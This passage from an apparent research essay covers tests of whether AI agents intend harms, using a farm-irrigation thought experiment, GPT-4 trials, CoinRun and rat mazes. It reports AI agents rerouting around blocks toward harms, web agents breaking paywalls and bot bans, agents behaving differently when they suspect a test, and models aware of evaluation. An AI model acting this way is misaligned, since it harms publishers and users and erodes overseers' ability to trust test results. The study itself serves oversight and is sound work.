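The proof relies on the fact that fixing an outcome at the value it would have had anyway does not change how good the original policy is. So if an optimal agent abandons that policy, the alternative must now be at least as good, and the inequality holds. Conversely, if the alternative has become better, an optimal agent must switch to it. If the two are equally good, an optimal agent could keep the original policy, but the assumption about ties rules this out.

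Real agents meet these conditions only approximately, so a tester may miss an intent to harm or see one that isn't there. A farm agent that overlooks news that the wetland will dry out anyway may keep pumping, as if the harm had never mattered to it. An agent that is sensitive to irrelevant changes in its instructions may switch sources for reasons unrelated to the wetland. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under the behavioural version, a very broad range of systems could count as having intent, and that this version fits better the more a system resembles a rational agent.

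One result cited in support of the approach comes from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which shows that the way a robust agent adapts to interventions reveals its model of what causes what. For example, suppose a doctor treats patients whose diseases an observer can't see. The observer can work out how the diseases are related by curing one of them across the population and watching how the doctor's treatments change. In simulations, Richens and Everitt recovered this causal structure with high accuracy, even from agents that adapted rather poorly. This is encouraging for testers, but the simulated tasks had far fewer variables than a desktop or a farm.

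### Two ways to cut the link

Ward and colleagues built on a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, someone who performs an action intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to whether the outcome occurred.

An action can make no difference to whether a harm occurs, either because something else guarantees the harm or because something blocks it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus so that he can get an inheritance. The bomb would make no difference if Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, or if he were wearing a bomb-proof vest.

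If Louis wants only Rufus dead, he has no reason to plant the bomb in either case. The heart attack gives Louis what he wanted, so he can go home, but the vest leaves Rufus alive, so Louis still has a reason to kill him and may turn to poison. The blocked-path test mirrors the guarantee test in this way. An agent that pursues a harm should stop working toward it when it is certain, and look for another way to cause it when someone has prevented it. An agent that doesn't care about the harm has no reason to change its behavior in either case, as long as its task is unaffected.

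Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal definition uses the guarantee, as the later one does, but they use a block for the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it kills one person. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the bystander did not intend the death, because he would have pulled the lever even if the person on the side track had survived.

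The legal philosopher Duff reasons in the same way in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. He holds that an action at least partly fails if an intended effect does not occur. His main example is a Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. The plan would not have failed if nobody had died, so Barrett did not intend the deaths, even if he foresaw them. Similarly, a man who escapes London on the first available plane does not intend to go to Manchester, even if he knows the plane is going there, because he would still have escaped if it landed at Luton. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies Duff's account to programs that learn from rewards without planning ahead, and notes that the account does not explicitly require planning.

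Neither kind of test detects oblique intent. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* discusses a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on it, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. He would plant the bomb whether they were certain to survive or going to die anyway. The deaths are therefore incidental by both tests, although the law may well treat him as a murderer.

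### Four agents and three interventions

To see what the tests predict on the farm, suppose a watered crop is worth 100 to every agent. Water from the river costs 10, and water from the well or the reservoir costs 14. A dry wetland is worth 6 to the agent that wants it for its own sake. In the variant with the birds, a dry wetland saves 6 worth of crop, so it is also worth 6 to the agent in that variant. It is a loss of 3 to the reluctant agent and worth 0 to the indifferent agent.

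With no intervention, all four agents pump from the river. The indifferent agent gets 90 from the river and 86 from either alternative. Both agents that pursue the harm get 96 from the river, 92 from the well and 86 from the reservoir. The reluctant agent gets 87 from the river, 86 from the reservoir and 83 from the well. The pump logs therefore look the same in all four cases, which is the farmer's original problem.

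The farmer can set up a route block by locking the river pump. For a harm-only block, the farmer can lay a pipe that refills the wetland whenever the river pump runs, so that pumping from the river no longer dries the wetland but pumping from the well still does. For the guarantee, the farmer can close the wetland's inlet for the season, so that the wetland dries out whichever source the agent uses. A guarantee test like this belongs in a simulation, because it would cause the harm the farmer is worried about.

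The table gives each agent's best choice, with the values that decide it in brackets.

| Agent | Route block | Harm-only block | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Well or reservoir (86 each) | River (90; well and reservoir 86) | River (90; well and reservoir 86) |
| Wants the harm as an end | Well (92; reservoir 86) | Well (92; river 90, reservoir 86) | River (96; well and reservoir 92) |
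| Wants the harm as a means | Well (92; reservoir 86) | Well (92; river 90, reservoir 86) | River (96; well and reservoir 92) |
| Reluctant | Reservoir (86; well 83) | River (90; reservoir 86, well 83) | River (87; well and reservoir 83) |

The route block separates the reluctant agent from the two that pursue the harm, but the indifferent agent might choose the well by chance. The harm-only block removes that ambiguity because the river remains the cheapest source, and an agent with no interest in a dry wetland has no reason to leave the river. Only the two agents that pursue the harm move to the well, giving up 4 in cheap water to gain 6 from the dry wetland.

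None of these interventions distinguishes wanting the harm as an end from wanting it as a means, but Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment that would. To test whether a system values something for itself, they cut the links from that thing to whatever it affects and check whether the system still responds to changes in it. In their example, a mouse on ice goes left or right in search of cheese and adapts if the ice starts to carry it the wrong way. It stops adapting if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, because position mattered only as a means.

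Nets over the crop would cut such a link on the farm. With the nets up and the harm-only block in place, the agent that wanted the wetland dry only because of the birds would keep using the river, while the agent that wants it dry for its own sake would still switch to the well.

### Where the two tests disagree

At these prices, all four agents keep pumping from the river when the harm is certain. The guarantee test therefore fails to identify the two agents that pursue the harm, whereas both kinds of block identify them. The river is the cheapest source, so those two would use it even if they cared nothing about the wetland. Making the harm certain removes the extra 6 that the river offered over the reservoir, but the river is still cheaper by 4.

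Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case with the same structure. Suppose Louis wants both Rufus and another guest, Sibella, to die, and either death alone would be enough reason for him to plant the bomb. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. A simple test applied to each death separately would imply that he intended neither. As with Alice's donation, the solution is to consider the outcomes together.

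The same approach works on the farm. For an agent that wants the wetland dry, the reservoir would be as good as the river if it came with both a dry wetland and the river's low price. Both are needed, so they form a minimal set and the agent counts as intending the harm. For the indifferent agent, the low price alone is enough. This suggests a better version of the guarantee test. The farmer first subsidises the reservoir so that its water costs 9, slightly less than the river's. The indifferent and reluctant agents switch to the reservoir straight away. The two agents that pursue the harm stay with the river, which is worth 96 to them, while the reservoir is worth 91. If the farmer then makes the harm certain, the reservoir's value to them rises to 97 and they switch too.

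With this subsidy in place, the guarantee can also detect a pursuit that a route block misses. Suppose the well has silted up and its water now costs 40. If the farmer locks the river pump, an agent that wants the wetland dry gets 66 from the well and 91 from the reservoir, so it chooses the reservoir. An agent with no interest in the wetland would too. The first agent still wants the wetland dry, but the only remaining way to dry it costs more than the harm is worth to that agent.

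Guaranteeing the harm helps explain why an agent pays 10 for river water when the reservoir charges 9. The agent may want the wetland dry, but it may also have missed the subsidy or be using the river out of habit. Once the harm was certain, an agent that wanted the wetland dry would move to the reservoir, whereas one that had missed the subsidy or was acting out of habit would keep pumping from the river.

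The harm-only block is more informative than the route block in this case, provided the farmer records every change of behaviour, not just switches to another harmful route. Once pumping from the river no longer dries the wetland, the river is worth 90 to the agent that wants the wetland dry and the reservoir is worth 91, so the agent gives up on the harm and takes the cheaper reservoir water. A tester who looked only for rerouting would call this a negative result, even though the agent switched sources when nothing about the river had changed except its effect on the wetland.

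The two tests measure slightly different things. If the agent changes its choice once the harm is guaranteed, this shows that the harm decided its choice between the two options. Rerouting shows that the agent will give something up to cause the harm, even if cheap water alone would have led to its first choice. A guarantee is most useful for testing behaviour that doesn't help with the task, such as running the pump all night after the crops have had enough water. If the agent stops doing this once the wetland is certain to dry out, it was probably running the pump to cause the harm.

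### Early demonstrations

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When researchers later placed it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin could not fully explain why it ran there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did not continue to the end when the coin was in front of it, so it intended to get the coin under the behavioural definition. Ward and colleagues admit that they could not check every possible combination of outcomes, as the full definition requires.

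Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. They wrote a prompt, added a sentence that made some outcome certain, and counted the model's policy as changed if the meaning of its answer changed. These trials were demonstrations with individual prompts, so they illustrate a method but provide little evidence of how often a model behaves in a given way.

In one trial, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

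In another experiment, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. If the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting, so it was not trying to get the user to name just any fruit. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 worked towards "monkey" until the user said it, then moved on to "banana", so it treated the intermediate step as something to bring about.

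The last trial went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing dangerous instructions, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to do what the text described, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to give the user dangerous knowledge, because it refused when the user already had that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the added sentence named the subject. They compare this with a story in which Louis, on his way to murder his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. GPT-4 may instead have understood the text from the start, but given more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful once the subject was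 named. In that case, they say, informing the user may have been intentional after all.

In either case, the added sentence not only made an outcome certain but also changed how GPT-4 interpreted the request or what it prioritized. It could have helped to add a control in which the user named the subject without claiming to know anything about it. If GPT-4 had refused that request too, the user's existing knowledge would not have been needed to explain the refusal. The same precaution applies to a blocked path. If the farmer tells the agent that a new pipe protects the wetland, the agent learns that the pipe is there and may also learn for the first time that someone cares about the wetland.

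## Choosing where to block so that harm and task come apart

Suppose the farmer locks the river pump and the agent turns to the well. The most obvious innocent explanation is that it is still trying to water the crops. The river feeds the well, so drawing from either one removes river water, which both supplies the crops and starves the wetland. Rerouting shows that the agent is pursuing the harm only if the tester can rule this explanation out, and that depends largely on where the tester places the block.

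### The nearest plan still allowed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described a general form of the problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Suppose an AI ranks plan X highest, and its programmers add a penalty P that they think covers X and everything like it. The next-best plan may then be X′, the plan most similar to X that does not trigger P.

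The article's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it considers cocaine. When they penalise a list of drugs, it considers inventing one that isn't on the list. When they penalise drugging people by machine, it plans to pay humans to do it, and later to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take heroin voluntarily.

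The AI scores plans by how much they raise its measure of happiness, and addiction isn't part of the score. Drugs raise that measure efficiently, so high-scoring plans also tend to addict people. Anyone watching this sequence might therefore mistakenly conclude that the AI wanted people to be addicted.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why the replacement plan tends to be so close to the original. The forbidden behaviour probably scored highly under the reward the AI was maximising, which is why the AI was doing it. A similar plan is likely to keep most of that reward and most of the harm.

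For the farm, let T(r) be the net value of route r to the task. An agent indifferent to the harm takes the route with the highest T and, if a lock removes that route, takes the one with the next highest. It will therefore repeat the harm whenever both routes are harmful.

There is reason to expect this on the farm, because water close to the surface is cheap to pump and also keeps the wetland wet. Suppose water costs 10 from the river, 12 from the well, 13 from a spring that feeds the river and 14 from the reservoir. If a watered crop is worth 100, these sources are worth 90, 88, 87 and 86 to an agent that is indifferent to the wetland. If the farmer locks the river pump, the agent uses the well. If the farmer locks the well too, it uses the spring. The agent has then rerouted twice to the same harm without any interest in the wetland, and the farmer would have learned little more from a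 third lock of the same kind than from the first. The ditch and the letter to the river authority, discussed earlier, were better evidence because neither would have watered the crops.

Yudkowsky's article is about penalties in an AI's goals, whereas a lock removes an option from the world, but the two have much the same effect on an agent that chooses the best available plan. Yudkowsky expects the pattern only when the AI searches for plans by their consequences, or by some similar criterion, in a domain too rich for anyone to list all the plans near the forbidden one. A programmer can check every square in tic-tac-toe and confirm that none works almost like the centre, but nobody can check every option on a farm or a desktop computer.

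An agent can also repeat a harm because the same mistake leads to it by more than one route. In the article's hypothetical example, an early chess program keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If the programmer forbids that, the program may throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. It has then found another way to lose its queen, even though losing the queen defeats its own aim. The login case from Jones and colleagues' study, in which the agent had misread its task, could follow the same pattern.

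### Blocking after the fork

A harm-only block has to prevent the harm and leave the task's payoff unchanged. When the agent pumps from the river, water flows through the irrigation pipe to the crops. The pumping also lowers the river, so less water reaches the wetland and it dries out. Locking the pump would stop both effects. To stop only the harm, the tester has to intervene after the pumping, at a step that affects only the wetland.

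The pipe that refills the wetland whenever the river pump runs is a block of this kind. With the pipe in place, an agent indifferent to the wetland keeps using the river pump, while an agent trying to dry it out has a reason to switch to the well.

This design uses the agent's first choice as a control. If an indifferent agent chose the river, then T(river) was at least as high as T for any other source. The harm-only block changes none of these values, so the river is still at least as good as any other source. The farmer can therefore predict that an indifferent agent will keep choosing the river, even without knowing T for the other sources. To interpret a lock on the pump, the farmer would need to know whether the well or the reservoir is worth more to the task, and outside an invented example nobody knows the values an agent assigns to its options. The farmer does need to watch some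 unblocked runs, because an agent that regards two sources as equally good might alternate between them even without a block.

However, a harm-only block can miss a weak interest in the harm. Under such a block, an agent to which a dry wetland is worth h will switch from the river to the well only if h exceeds the extra cost of well water over river water. After a lock, the river is unavailable, so h only has to exceed the extra cost of well water over reservoir water. At the prices in the earlier table, where river water cost 10 and the other two 14, those thresholds are 4 and 0. An agent to which the harm was worth 2 would choose the well after a lock but stay with the river under a harm-only block. This seems an acceptable drawback given that a harm-only block removes the shared-cause explanation, especially as a tester can run both.

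The separate supply has to keep up with the pump. If it delivered a fixed amount, the agent could overwhelm it by pumping harder. That would be informative if the crops already had enough water, but a tester looking only for a switch to another source would miss it. The supply must also leave some other way to dry the wetland. Otherwise, an agent seeking to dry it might realize this was impossible and give up, and it would then look like an indifferent agent.

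The rule is harder to apply in the variant with the birds, where a wet wetland means more birds and a smaller harvest. Because the harm contributes to the payoff, no block can prevent the harm and leave the whole payoff intact. The tester can preserve only the part that doesn't depend on the harm, which is the water and its price. If the agent then moves to the well to get rid of the birds, it is pursuing the harm as a means, and the test has correctly detected this.

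The agent also has to be able to see that the harm has failed. If it pumps from the river and simply assumes that the wetland is drying, it has no reason to try anything else, even if it wants the wetland dry. The farmer could add the wetland's water level to the daily report, which already gives soil moisture and river level. The level should be in the report from the start, and in the unblocked runs too, so that it isn't a new reading when the block begins. The run also has to last long enough that the level would have fallen if the pumping had worked. If the agent never looked at the level, according to the logs, its failure to reroute is weak evidence about what it would have done had it known, although an agent that wanted the wetland dry would probably have looked.

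A block that stops only the harm is often easier to build in software than on a farm. In Zhou and colleagues' hot-tub task, a tester could take the session an agent had chosen, lower its temperature to a safe 36 °C and update its listing, while leaving a second session at 40 °C. The agent could still book the first session at the same price and time, so only an agent that wanted the water to be too hot would have a reason to switch.

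In the login case, the tester could let the agent change the machine-wide setting but put the machine behind a gateway that rejects password logins for every account except the new user's. The new user can log in, so an agent that had misread the task would consider it finished. An agent that wanted the machine open to attack would find that other password logins still failed, and might try to tamper with the gateway.

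### Moving one of two outcomes

A tester can sometimes move one of two outcomes that occur together instead of blocking it. The CoinRun experiments are an early example with trained agents, and Ward and colleagues later reinterpreted them in terms of intention. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent only for reaching the coin, which in training was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level.

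In these levels, the coin was always at the end, so nobody could tell from the agent's success whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally still ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it used them to pursue a goal the researchers had not intended.

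An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, and Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by recording when an agent would have collected an invisible one. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The study suggests that the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters, lava and places where it might get stuck, so its higher score isn't clear evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

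Reaching the end of a level also meant both moving right and arriving at a wall. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it and kept going right every time, so it was pursuing something closer to "move right" than "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might also fit the behaviour. Each separation rules out only one explanation, so a tester on the farm who has separated the wetland from the irrigation may still have to separate the wetland from the level of the river.

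The same experiment gives a reason to be careful with evidence from inside a system. The agent had two learned parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin had been during training, but the actor ran past them. A tester who looked only at the critic would therefore have misidentified the goal the agent was pursuing.

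Langosco and colleagues found that an agent can also keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. In another game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. A farm agent trained where drying wetlands always saved the crop from birds might keep drying them on farms without birds. A harm-only block could detect this too, because the agent would still respond when the wetland stayed wet.

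Which of two outcomes an agent pursues depends partly on whether they ever occurred separately in its training. Langosco and colleagues' agents were much better at going for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. If a farm agent has only seen irrigation and dry wetlands together, its training gave it no reason to learn one aim rather than the other. Its past behaviour will not reveal which it learned, so the tester has to create a situation where the two aims lead to different actions.

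### The maze with a shared last stretch

Even when a block stops the harm but not the task, an agent that reroutes may be following a fixed repertoire rather than pursuing the harm. Suppose the agent was trained on land-drainage projects, where it learned to start the river pump and then, if the wetland gauge stayed high, the well. When only the harm is blocked, the gauge stays high, so the agent starts the well, just as an agent pursuing the harm would. But it would also start the well on a farm where the well had no connection to the wetland.

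Psychologists had the same difficulty with rats. In *Place vs. Response Learning*, Tolman and his colleagues describe three things a rat might learn when it repeatedly finds food in a maze. It might learn to follow paths with certain features (such as a pattern of knotholes), to turn right at the choice point, or to head for the food's location. All three get it to the food if the maze doesn't change. Similarly, a farm agent might have learned to use sources with a certain label, to take the next item on a menu, or to dry out the wetland.

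In 1930, Tolman and Honzik used a maze in which an animal that fell back on its next habit would reach a dead end. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes the layout. Three paths of increasing length led from the start to the food. Paths 1 and 2 shared the same last stretch, which path 3 avoided. A block at point A closed only path 1, while a block at point B closed the shared stretch and therefore both path 1 and path 2.

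Martinet and colleagues reproduced the procedure with 40 simulated rats. On the first day, each rat made three forced runs, one along each path, and nine free runs. On each of the next 13 days, it made ten runs with the block at A and two with no block; the unblocked runs maintained its preference for path 1. In the blocked runs, closed doors forced the rat to go up path 1 first. After it met the block and returned to the junction, the doors opened and it could choose between paths 2 and 3.

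After 130 runs of this kind, a rat had a lot of practice at taking path 2 when path 1 was blocked. On day 15, the block was at B for seven runs. The rat again went up path 1, met the block and returned to the junction. A rat that had only learned to try path 2 next would now take it and get stuck, while one that took account of where the block was would skip path 2 and take path 3, the longest of the three.

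Tolman and Honzik reported that their rats tended to take path 3, and the simulated rats also chose it significantly more often than path 2. The simulation shows one way this could work. Its rats learn which places are next to each other, and a signal spreads back from the food through these connections, weakening with distance. At a junction, the rat goes where the signal is strongest. A block at B cuts off the signal along paths 1 and 2, leaving only path 3. The rat's choice therefore depends on which paths still lead to the food, although this simple search through a map requires no sudden insight.

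Martinet and colleagues also built a maze four times as large and removed a group of simulated neurons that supplied a coarser map. Without these neurons, the rats no longer reliably chose the right detour. They had the same goal as the other rats, but the signal faded before it reached the junction. An AI agent pursuing a harm could likewise fail to reroute if the remaining route involved too many steps.

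### What later researchers made of it

*Comparative cognition in the 1930s* (Dewsbury, 2000) reports that Tolman and Honzik thought they had "definitely proved" insight in rats. Gilhousen in 1931, Keller and Hill in 1936, and Kuo in 1937 published studies questioning whether insight was needed to explain such behaviour. Kuo, a former student of Tolman's, called terms such as "insight" and "reasoning" "lazy substitutes for a more careful laboratory analysis". For the blocked-path test, whether the rats chose a path because of where it led matters more than whether they had insight.

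The strain of rat may also have mattered. Dewsbury discusses two studies from 1965 that compared the strain favoured in Tolman's experiments with one from the laboratory of Kenneth Spence, who explained learning by conditioning. Tolman's strain did better on elevated mazes and Spence's in closed alleys. Dewsbury considers this evidence only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that a result from one AI model in one simulated environment will hold for others.

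A more recent replication failure concerns a different maze, which Tolman and his colleagues introduced in 1946. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves found poor replicability and little evidence of shortcutting. The 1946 maze tests whether rats will take a new shortcut, whereas the 1930 maze tests whether they choose the right detour among paths they already know. The finding therefore does not refute the earlier result, but it suggests that relying heavily on any single classic maze is unwise.

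Repeated testing can also make learning look like foresight. The review *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* notes that most detour studies test the same individuals several times, and that several found improvement over trials. If a rat takes path 2 on its first run with the block at B and path 3 on its sixth, it may simply have learned that path 2 is closed. The first run is therefore the most informative. AI agents are easier to test in this respect, because testers can clear an agent's memory, including any notes it has saved, and observe as many first runs as they like.

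### Hull's habit families

The psychologist Clark Hull thought that habits could explain even the choice of path 3. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (1934), he defined a habit family as two or more sequences of habitual actions that can start from the same stimulus and end in the same reaction. For example, going left around a pool of water on a footpath and going right around it belong to one family, because both lead back to the path. The family is a hierarchy because the animal prefers some sequences, usually the shorter ones, to others.

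Hull also proposed that when one sequence reaches a goal in a new situation, the animal's learning transfers to the rest of the family without practice. He thought the sequences were linked by a small part of the final reaction, such as salivating before eating. This part comes to occur at the start of every sequence that leads to food, so it acts as a stimulus for all of them. An animal with such a family can switch routes when one is blocked, even without a map.

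Under a simple hierarchy, the rats would still take path 2, the next shortest. Hull appealed to inhibition to explain why they skip it. He argued that when a barrier prevents an animal from performing a habitual action, the tendency to perform it weakens, as a conditioned response does when an experimenter stops rewarding it. If the barrier is on a stretch that two paths share, the inhibition transfers from one path to the other. A rat blocked on path 1 is then less inclined to enter path 2 as well, so it takes path 3. Skipping path 2 therefore doesn't rule out every explanation based on habit.

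Hull gave his explanation after the result, in only a few sentences. It also has to explain why inhibition from a block at A did not put the rats off path 2. His notion of subordinate goals could explain this. If reaching the shared stretch is a goal in its own right, a block on that stretch would put the rats off every path that leads there, while a block earlier on path 1 would put them off only path 1. But such a hierarchy has to reflect which paths lead to the shared stretch, so it is much more than a fixed repertoire, which would have sent the rats down path 2 wherever the block was.

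Further experiments could test Hull's explanation. He expected inhibition to fade faster than the habits it suppresses, and he predicted that a disturbance such as a buzzer could lift it and send a rat back into a blind alley it had learned to avoid. If inhibition kept rats out of path 2, a pause or a buzzer just after they met the block at B should make more of them enter path 2. Rats that remembered where the block was would have no such reason to enter it.

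For an investigator on the farm, it matters more why the agent's habits are grouped together. If using the river and using the well are grouped because both water the crops, the shared-cause explanation still accounts for the agent's move to the well, even though the agent moved out of habit. If the habits are grouped because they all dry out the wetland, and the agent switches among them according to which ones still can, the harm is part of why it acts, and it would be as hard to stop as an agent that wrote out a plan.

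### Closing the habitual second choice

With the block at A, path 2 was both the rat's next habit and its best remaining route, so taking it showed little about how the rat had chosen. The block at B made the rat's next habit differ from its best remaining route. Similarly, for an AI agent, a single block should close both the agent's first choice and its habitual second choice.

This and the rule about leaving the task alone determine where the farmer's block should go. It should act after the water for the crops has branched off, at a point that the harmful effects of both the river pump and the well have to pass. Both reduce the flow in the channel that feeds the wetland, so the farmer can extend the separate supply to make up any shortfall there. Both pumps can then water the crops without drying the wetland. The agent could still dry it by digging a ditch to drain the water out on the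 far side.

Three agents that all begin with the river pump would then respond differently.

| Agent | Supply replaces water taken by the river pump only | Supply replaces water taken by either pump |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Stays with the river | Stays with the river |
| Starts the well whenever the gauge stays high | Well | Well |
| Pursues a dry wetland | Well | Ditch, if it is worth the cost |

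The agent with the fixed repertoire and the one pursuing the harm behave the same way under the narrower block. The wider block distinguishes them if the pursuing agent knows that the supply now covers the well. It needs some way to learn this before it chooses, as the rats did by running into the barrier. Otherwise it may try the well first, and the farmer has to wait to see what it does when the gauge still doesn't fall.

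If the second choice is also closed, the remaining ways to cause the harm are usually harder or more expensive, so an agent that wants the harm may still not pursue it. Suppose that river water is worth 90 to the agent, a dry wetland is worth 6, and digging a ditch subtracts 5. Using river water and digging the ditch gives a total of 91, compared with 90 for river water alone, so the agent digs. If digging subtracts 8, the total is 88 and the agent leaves the wetland alone, although it wants it dry as much as before. Not digging under the wider block is therefore weaker evidence that the harm was incidental, but digging is stronger evidence that the agent pursues the harm, since the ditch does nothing for the crops and an indifferent agent would have no reason to dig it.

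This test also needs the same preparations as the maze. The farmer can learn the agent's second choice by watching what it does when the river pump breaks down for ordinary reasons. The farmer can confirm that the river is still its first choice with unblocked runs, like the two free runs a day in the maze. The agent also needs to know that it can dig ditches, just as the rats had run along path 3 before anyone blocked the others.

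Even then, the agent might be digging the ditch only because it is the third item on a longer list. The farmer can check this by running the agent on a copy of the farm where the land beyond the wetland is higher, so that a ditch would bring water in. An agent working through a list would still dig the ditch, but one that was trying to dry out the wetland and had seen the survey map would not.

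## What the agent takes the block to mean

Locking the river pump changes both what the farm agent can do and what it believes. The agent learns that the pump won't run, and it may also conclude that the farmer doesn't want the pump to run or that somebody is watching the wetland. In the GPT-4 translation trial, one added sentence may have changed how the model understood the request, and a lock can similarly change how the farm agent understands its task. The agent's next choice depends on what it took the block to mean, so a tester has to consider that before drawing a conclusion from the choice.

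### Obstacle, prohibition or hint

An agent that reads the lock as an *obstacle* believes only that one route is unavailable. The blocked-path test assumes this reading, which distorts the result least, although the agent can still misjudge the obstacle. If it expects the pump to work again tomorrow, it may wait, and the farmer will see no rerouting even if the agent wants the wetland dry. It may also suspect that whatever broke the river pump will soon break the well's pump, and choose the reservoir for that reason.

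Web agents often misjudge obstacles in this way. In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models requests that depended on a particular web page and put a lasting barrier in front of it. The nine kinds of barrier ranged from dead links and server outages to paywalls, bans on bots and legal restrictions. Retrying never helped, yet most models took more steps when there was no legitimate substitute for the page than when there was one. One DeepSeek model averaged over 37 steps in the cases without a substitute, whereas tasks without a barrier typically took three to five.

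An agent may read the lock as a *prohibition*, but the lock doesn't show how far the rule extends. It might cover only this pump, or all river water, or anything that dries the wetland. An agent that wants the wetland dry but obeys what it takes to be a broad rule will go to the reservoir, and the farmer will see the same behaviour as from an agent that never cared whether the wetland dried. The first agent still wants the wetland dry, and may act on that wherever it sees no rule against it.

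Other agents get around a prohibition to finish their task. An indifferent agent that gives rules no weight, for example, might force the lock to get cheap water, and the wetland would dry out again. That would show disregard for the rule, which should worry the farmer in itself, but it wouldn't show that the agent was pursuing the harm.

Liu and colleagues measured this kind of disregard by counting violations, such as extracting text from behind a paywall or opening pages that a site had closed to automated visitors. Agents committed violations in 11.0% of runs on simulated websites and 17.7% of runs on recorded copies of real ones. On the simulated sites, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 28.7% for MiniMax 3.1 Flash. The users had asked for information and breaking the rule was a way to get it, so the violations can be explained without supposing that the agents wanted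 to hurt the publishers.

The agents had to infer the rules from the websites. When Liu and colleagues added the rules and a reporting checklist to one DeepSeek model's instructions, its violation rate fell from 11.0% to 8.3%. Not knowing the rules therefore explains at most about a quarter of that model's violations.

An agent that reads the block as a *hint* tries to work out what the tester is looking for. Suppose the river pump locks the day after the wetland dries out, and a wetland gauge appears in the daily report that same morning. An agent that wants the wetland dry might choose the reservoir until it thinks the test is over. An agent that had never thought about the wetland might also choose the reservoir, because it has just learned that someone cares about the wetland. A third might assume that the tester left the well open for it to find, and use the well to play along with the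 test. The farmer would then see what looks like pursuit of the harm.

The farm's prices show how easily a prohibition or a suspected test can hide a pursued harm. With the river pump locked, the well and the reservoir cost the same, and a dry wetland is worth 6 to an agent that pursues it. Let *k* be what it costs the agent, by its own standards, to break what it takes to be a rule. Let *p* be the probability it gives to a test, and *c* the penalty it expects if a tester catches it drying the wetland. It turns to the well only if

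6 > *k* + *pc*.

If the agent sees no rule and thinks there is a one in ten chance of a test, only a penalty above 60 will keep it away from the well. If it is certain of a test, a penalty above 6 is enough. So if the agent doesn't reroute, that shows only that the harm is worth no more to it than *k* + *pc*, which could be a lot. Under a harm-only block, the extra cost of well water lowers the threshold of 6 to 2.

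### Agents that suspect a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish evaluation transcripts from those of ordinary use. A model may write that it suspects a test, or the suspicion may be detectable only in its internal workings.

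Such suspicion is now common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its latest findings in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

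A model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Anthropic looked for cases where a model did act on it, using tools that read the model's internal states and a second model that scored each transcript. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic published little or nothing about how the choices changed. A tester on the farm would need to know this, since awareness of a test could lead an agent to go to either the reservoir or the well.

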